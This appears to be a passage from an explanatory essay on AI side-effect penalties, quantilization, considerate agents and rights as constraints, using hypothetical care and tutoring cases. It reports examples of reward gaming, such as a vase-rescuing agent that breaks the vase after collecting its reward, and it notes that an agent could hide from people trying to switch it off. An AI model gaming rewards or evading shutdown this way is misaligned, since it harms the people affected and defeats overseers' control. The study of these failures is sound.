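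Designers could choose a better base, such as one built from teachers who always give every pupil some help. Ana would then get some hours at any $q$, because the quantilizer can't choose an action that isn't in the base. Her protection would come from the teachers' standards. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple, and raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. When ordinary practice serves some people badly, most of the actions in a base drawn from it may be bad for them.

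The guarantee can also fail when the objective misses benefits as well as harms. Suppose half of all teaching plans do Ana 10 units of good that the objective doesn't record, and the other half do her 10 units of unrecorded harm. Ordinary teaching looks harmless on average, but a quantilizer could choose only from the harmful half. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) proves that if the unrecorded part can be arbitrarily good or bad, and designers know only its average under the base, quantilizing has no guarantee, whereas imitating the base does.

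Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards, using human demonstrations as the base. In one, the real goal was for a hopping figure to stay up and travel, but the reward measured how far it leaned forward. A system trained to maximise the reward leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximisers on the real goal in all three tasks. They did substantially better than plain imitation only on the hopping task with $q = 0.01$, and somewhat worse on the other two. The tasks involved nobody besides the player, so they couldn't show who bears the remaining harm.

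Restraint also reduces performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weaker optimisation restricts all of a system's planning, and that the added safety probably wouldn't justify the lost performance. It describes shortening the planning horizon as more promising, citing 2025 experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which short-sighted training, combined with approval feedback, stopped language-model agents from gaming their rewards over several steps. A shorter horizon wouldn't help Ana, because the program can neglect her in a single step.

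### Penalties for side effects

A designer can also charge a system for what it changes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the action, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state to compare it with, $d$ measures the deviation, and $\beta$ sets the price. Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

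$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

$R(s; x)$ is 1 if the agent is already in state $x$, 0 if it can never get there, and usually lower the more steps it needs.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a box blocked the way to a goal. Without a penalty, the agent took the shortest route and pushed the box into a corner, where nothing could move it again. With the relative reachability penalty, it took a slightly longer route and left the box where it could still be moved.

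The choice of baseline affects how the agent treats people. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it, because eating it would have changed the world irreversibly. Setting the baseline to what would have happened if the agent had never acted avoids this, but can cause a different problem. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt collected its reward and then put the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. A system rewarded for finding Rosa a carer could have the same incentive to cancel the carer afterwards. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes the incentive.

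Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use that comparison in attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals as well as its main one. If $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could achieve goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, the agent maximises

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

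In one gridworld, a person paced back and forth near the agent's route. An ordinary agent bumped into the person, but the AUP agent reached its goal without doing so, even though its 30 auxiliary goals were random and none concerned people. This can work because an action that damages something usually affects the agent's ability to achieve many goals. AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, since an agent that hid from people trying to switch it off would gain ability.

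These are toy worlds, and Krakovna and colleagues accept that exact relative reachability is impractical in larger ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to language-model agents and reports far fewer ethical violations in simulated games without a loss of reward. However, a low overall rate of violations could still leave some people unsafe.

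### Doing nothing as the baseline

Under AUP, an agent that does nothing receives no penalty, whatever condition the people around it are in. Suppose Rosa has 1 hour of care a week and three other clients have 33 hours each. The scheduling software loses one point for every hour a client loses compared with leaving the schedule alone. This discourages it from taking Rosa's only hour. But if it gave everyone 25 hours, it would lose 24 points, because the other three clients would lose 8 hours each. The 24 hours Rosa gained would not offset this. If the penalty applied to increases as well as decreases, as AUP's does, it would be 48 points.

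An unweighted penalty therefore favours people who are already well off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's rule of holding unmentioned attributes constant had the same effect and left Rosa with her 1 hour.

The inaction baseline is worse for people who depend on someone else to act. If Owen's care system is responsible for his meals and does nothing, he doesn't eat, so by this standard leaving him unfed has no side effects. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with a car on a winding road. If the agent stops steering, the car crashes, so measured against that baseline, spilling coffee inside the car incurs no penalty. They suggest following the road as a better baseline, but say such baselines are hard to define for tasks in general. For Owen, the better baseline would be what a good carer does, which again raises the question of who writes the carer's standards.

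Both measures also depend only on what the agent itself could still do. If a household robot puts the front-door key on a high shelf, a wheelchair user who lives there can't get out, but the robot gets little or no penalty because it can still reach the key.

### Whose losses count

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, replace the agent's own abilities with other people's prospects. When the agent finishes its task in state $s'$, it receives, on top of its own reward,

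$$\gamma \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\, V^{(i)}_j(s')$$

Here $V^{(i)}_j(s')$ is a guess at how well person $i$ will do from state $s'$, $P(V_{ij})$ is the probability that the guess is right, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. The weight $\alpha_i$, which the paper calls a caring coefficient, sets how much person $i$ matters to the agent.

In a variant where both agents act at the same time, Alamdari and colleagues put them in a gridworld workshop with one key. Each had to use the key to make a box, and each lost points for every step it took. The first agent's behaviour depended on the weight it gave the second:

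| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 |

A very small weight is enough to prevent the worst outcome here, because the agent loses only 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90. When the agent must give up more points to help, its behaviour depends more on the size of the weight. In another example, Alice loses 20 points whenever someone walks through her garden, which lies on the shortest way to an exit. With a weight of 0 on Alice, the agent tramples her flowers. With a weight of 1, it walks round them. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence so that a third person, Bob, has to take the long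 way too, because Alice's loss if Bob walked through would count as 200.

The formula can also use options, meaning tasks that people may want to carry out and can start only in certain conditions. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot chef in a kitchen shared by students, one of whom has a severe nut allergy. Suppose she is the next user on 1 day in 100, cleaning up properly takes 1 point off the robot's score, and the total weight on other people's options is 50. Keeping the kitchen safe for her is worth half a point, so the robot leaves the nuts on the counter. If the formula also counts how much each person would lose, and her loss is 20 times what the basic version assumes, keeping the kitchen safe is worth 10 points, so the robot cleans up.

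Both papers suggest rules that give more weight to whoever would be worst off, and the 2021 paper illustrates how these differ from a rule against doing harm. In its example, several agents want to play with a doll, and those far away have a long walk to get it. An agent that maximises everyone's average prospects leaves the doll near most of the others. One that considers the worst case puts it where the longest walk is as short as possible. One that counts only losses from the starting position doesn't move the doll, because moving it would make one of them worse off, so the agents with the longest walks still have them.

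To set any of these weights, designers have to compare people's gains and losses. Measuring Alice's losses on a scale ten times larger than Bob's has the same effect as giving her ten times his weight. Alamdari and colleagues leave this problem open, along with how to get realistic estimates of what other people value.

### Rights as side constraints

However high the price, a large enough gain will pay it. Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor for his organs. With a penalty equivalent to three lives for each killing, the operation still comes out one life ahead. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that rights don't work like this. He treated them as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal:

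$$\text{maximise } W(a) \text{ over the actions } a \text{ that violate nobody's rights}$$

A constraint against killing forbids the surgeon to kill the visitor, whether this would save five people or five million. Nozick distinguished such a constraint from the goal of minimising violations. A sheriff who framed an innocent man to prevent a murderous riot might reduce the number of rights violations, but he would still violate the man's rights. Nozick's reason was that people are separate, each with one life, and no larger social being benefits when one of them is sacrificed. He left open whether a constraint could be broken to prevent a catastrophe.

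Constraints of this kind would stop a system from killing people to replace them with people who score higher, or from making the music school's beginner work unpaid for the pianist. They would stop a program from forcing Nell out of her job, but probably not from recommending flats near a university.

Nozick's constraints do not help Ana, because tutoring her classmates violates no right that he would recognise. The rights he recognised mostly forbid interference, and he thought that taxing people to help others infringed them. If A rightfully owned 80 of the 100 units of income, the constraints would prevent a government from moving any of A's income to B for a wheelchair. They can therefore protect an unequal starting point, as the baseline of inaction does.

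Designers could add rights to assistance. If every pupil had a right to 5 hours of tuition, Ana would get 5 hours and no more, because the program would still maximise the average within the rules. The class average would be 79. Rights to assistance can also conflict, as they would among the ten people who each needed five units of food and had only 40 between them. Rights against interference conflict less often, since everyone can usually respect them all by doing nothing.

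### Stating the constraints and handling risk

A constraint protects people only from what its designers thought to forbid. If the care agency's software may not reduce Rosa's hours, it can still move them to three in the morning, when she will probably cancel. Turner and colleagues argue for a general penalty partly because they doubt that designers can specify every relevant constraint. Broad constraints, on the other hand, forbid too much. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent forbidden to do anything irreversible could never make an omelette, even for someone who wanted one.

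Risk is harder to deal with, because almost every useful action has some chance of injuring someone. A rule against any such chance would prevent delivery robots from making deliveries. Designers could instead forbid actions with more than, say, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a person. If each trip has a 1 in 2,000 chance, this rule allows every trip, but over 2,000 trips the chance of at least one death is 63 per cent. Applying the same limit to the whole year's deliveries would forbid the robot from starting them.

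Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that ignoring possibilities below a probability threshold, even extremely remote ones, damages people's ability to make rational decisions. Multiplying each risk by a penalty would avoid the threshold, but a large enough gain could then outweigh someone's right again. Nozick also saw this difficulty when he asked how small a chance of harm a person may impose on someone else without violating their rights.

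Whatever limit the designers choose, they also have to decide whether it applies to the average risk or to each person's risk. Suppose a year of pavement deliveries by robot gives each sighted pedestrian a 1 in 10 million chance of serious injury and each blind pedestrian a 1 in 100,000 chance. If 1 per cent of pedestrians are blind, the average risk is about 1 in 5 million. That satisfies an average limit of 1 in a million, although each blind pedestrian faces ten times that risk. If the limit applied to each person, the company would have to measure the risk to blind people separately, then make the robots safer for them or stop using the robots.
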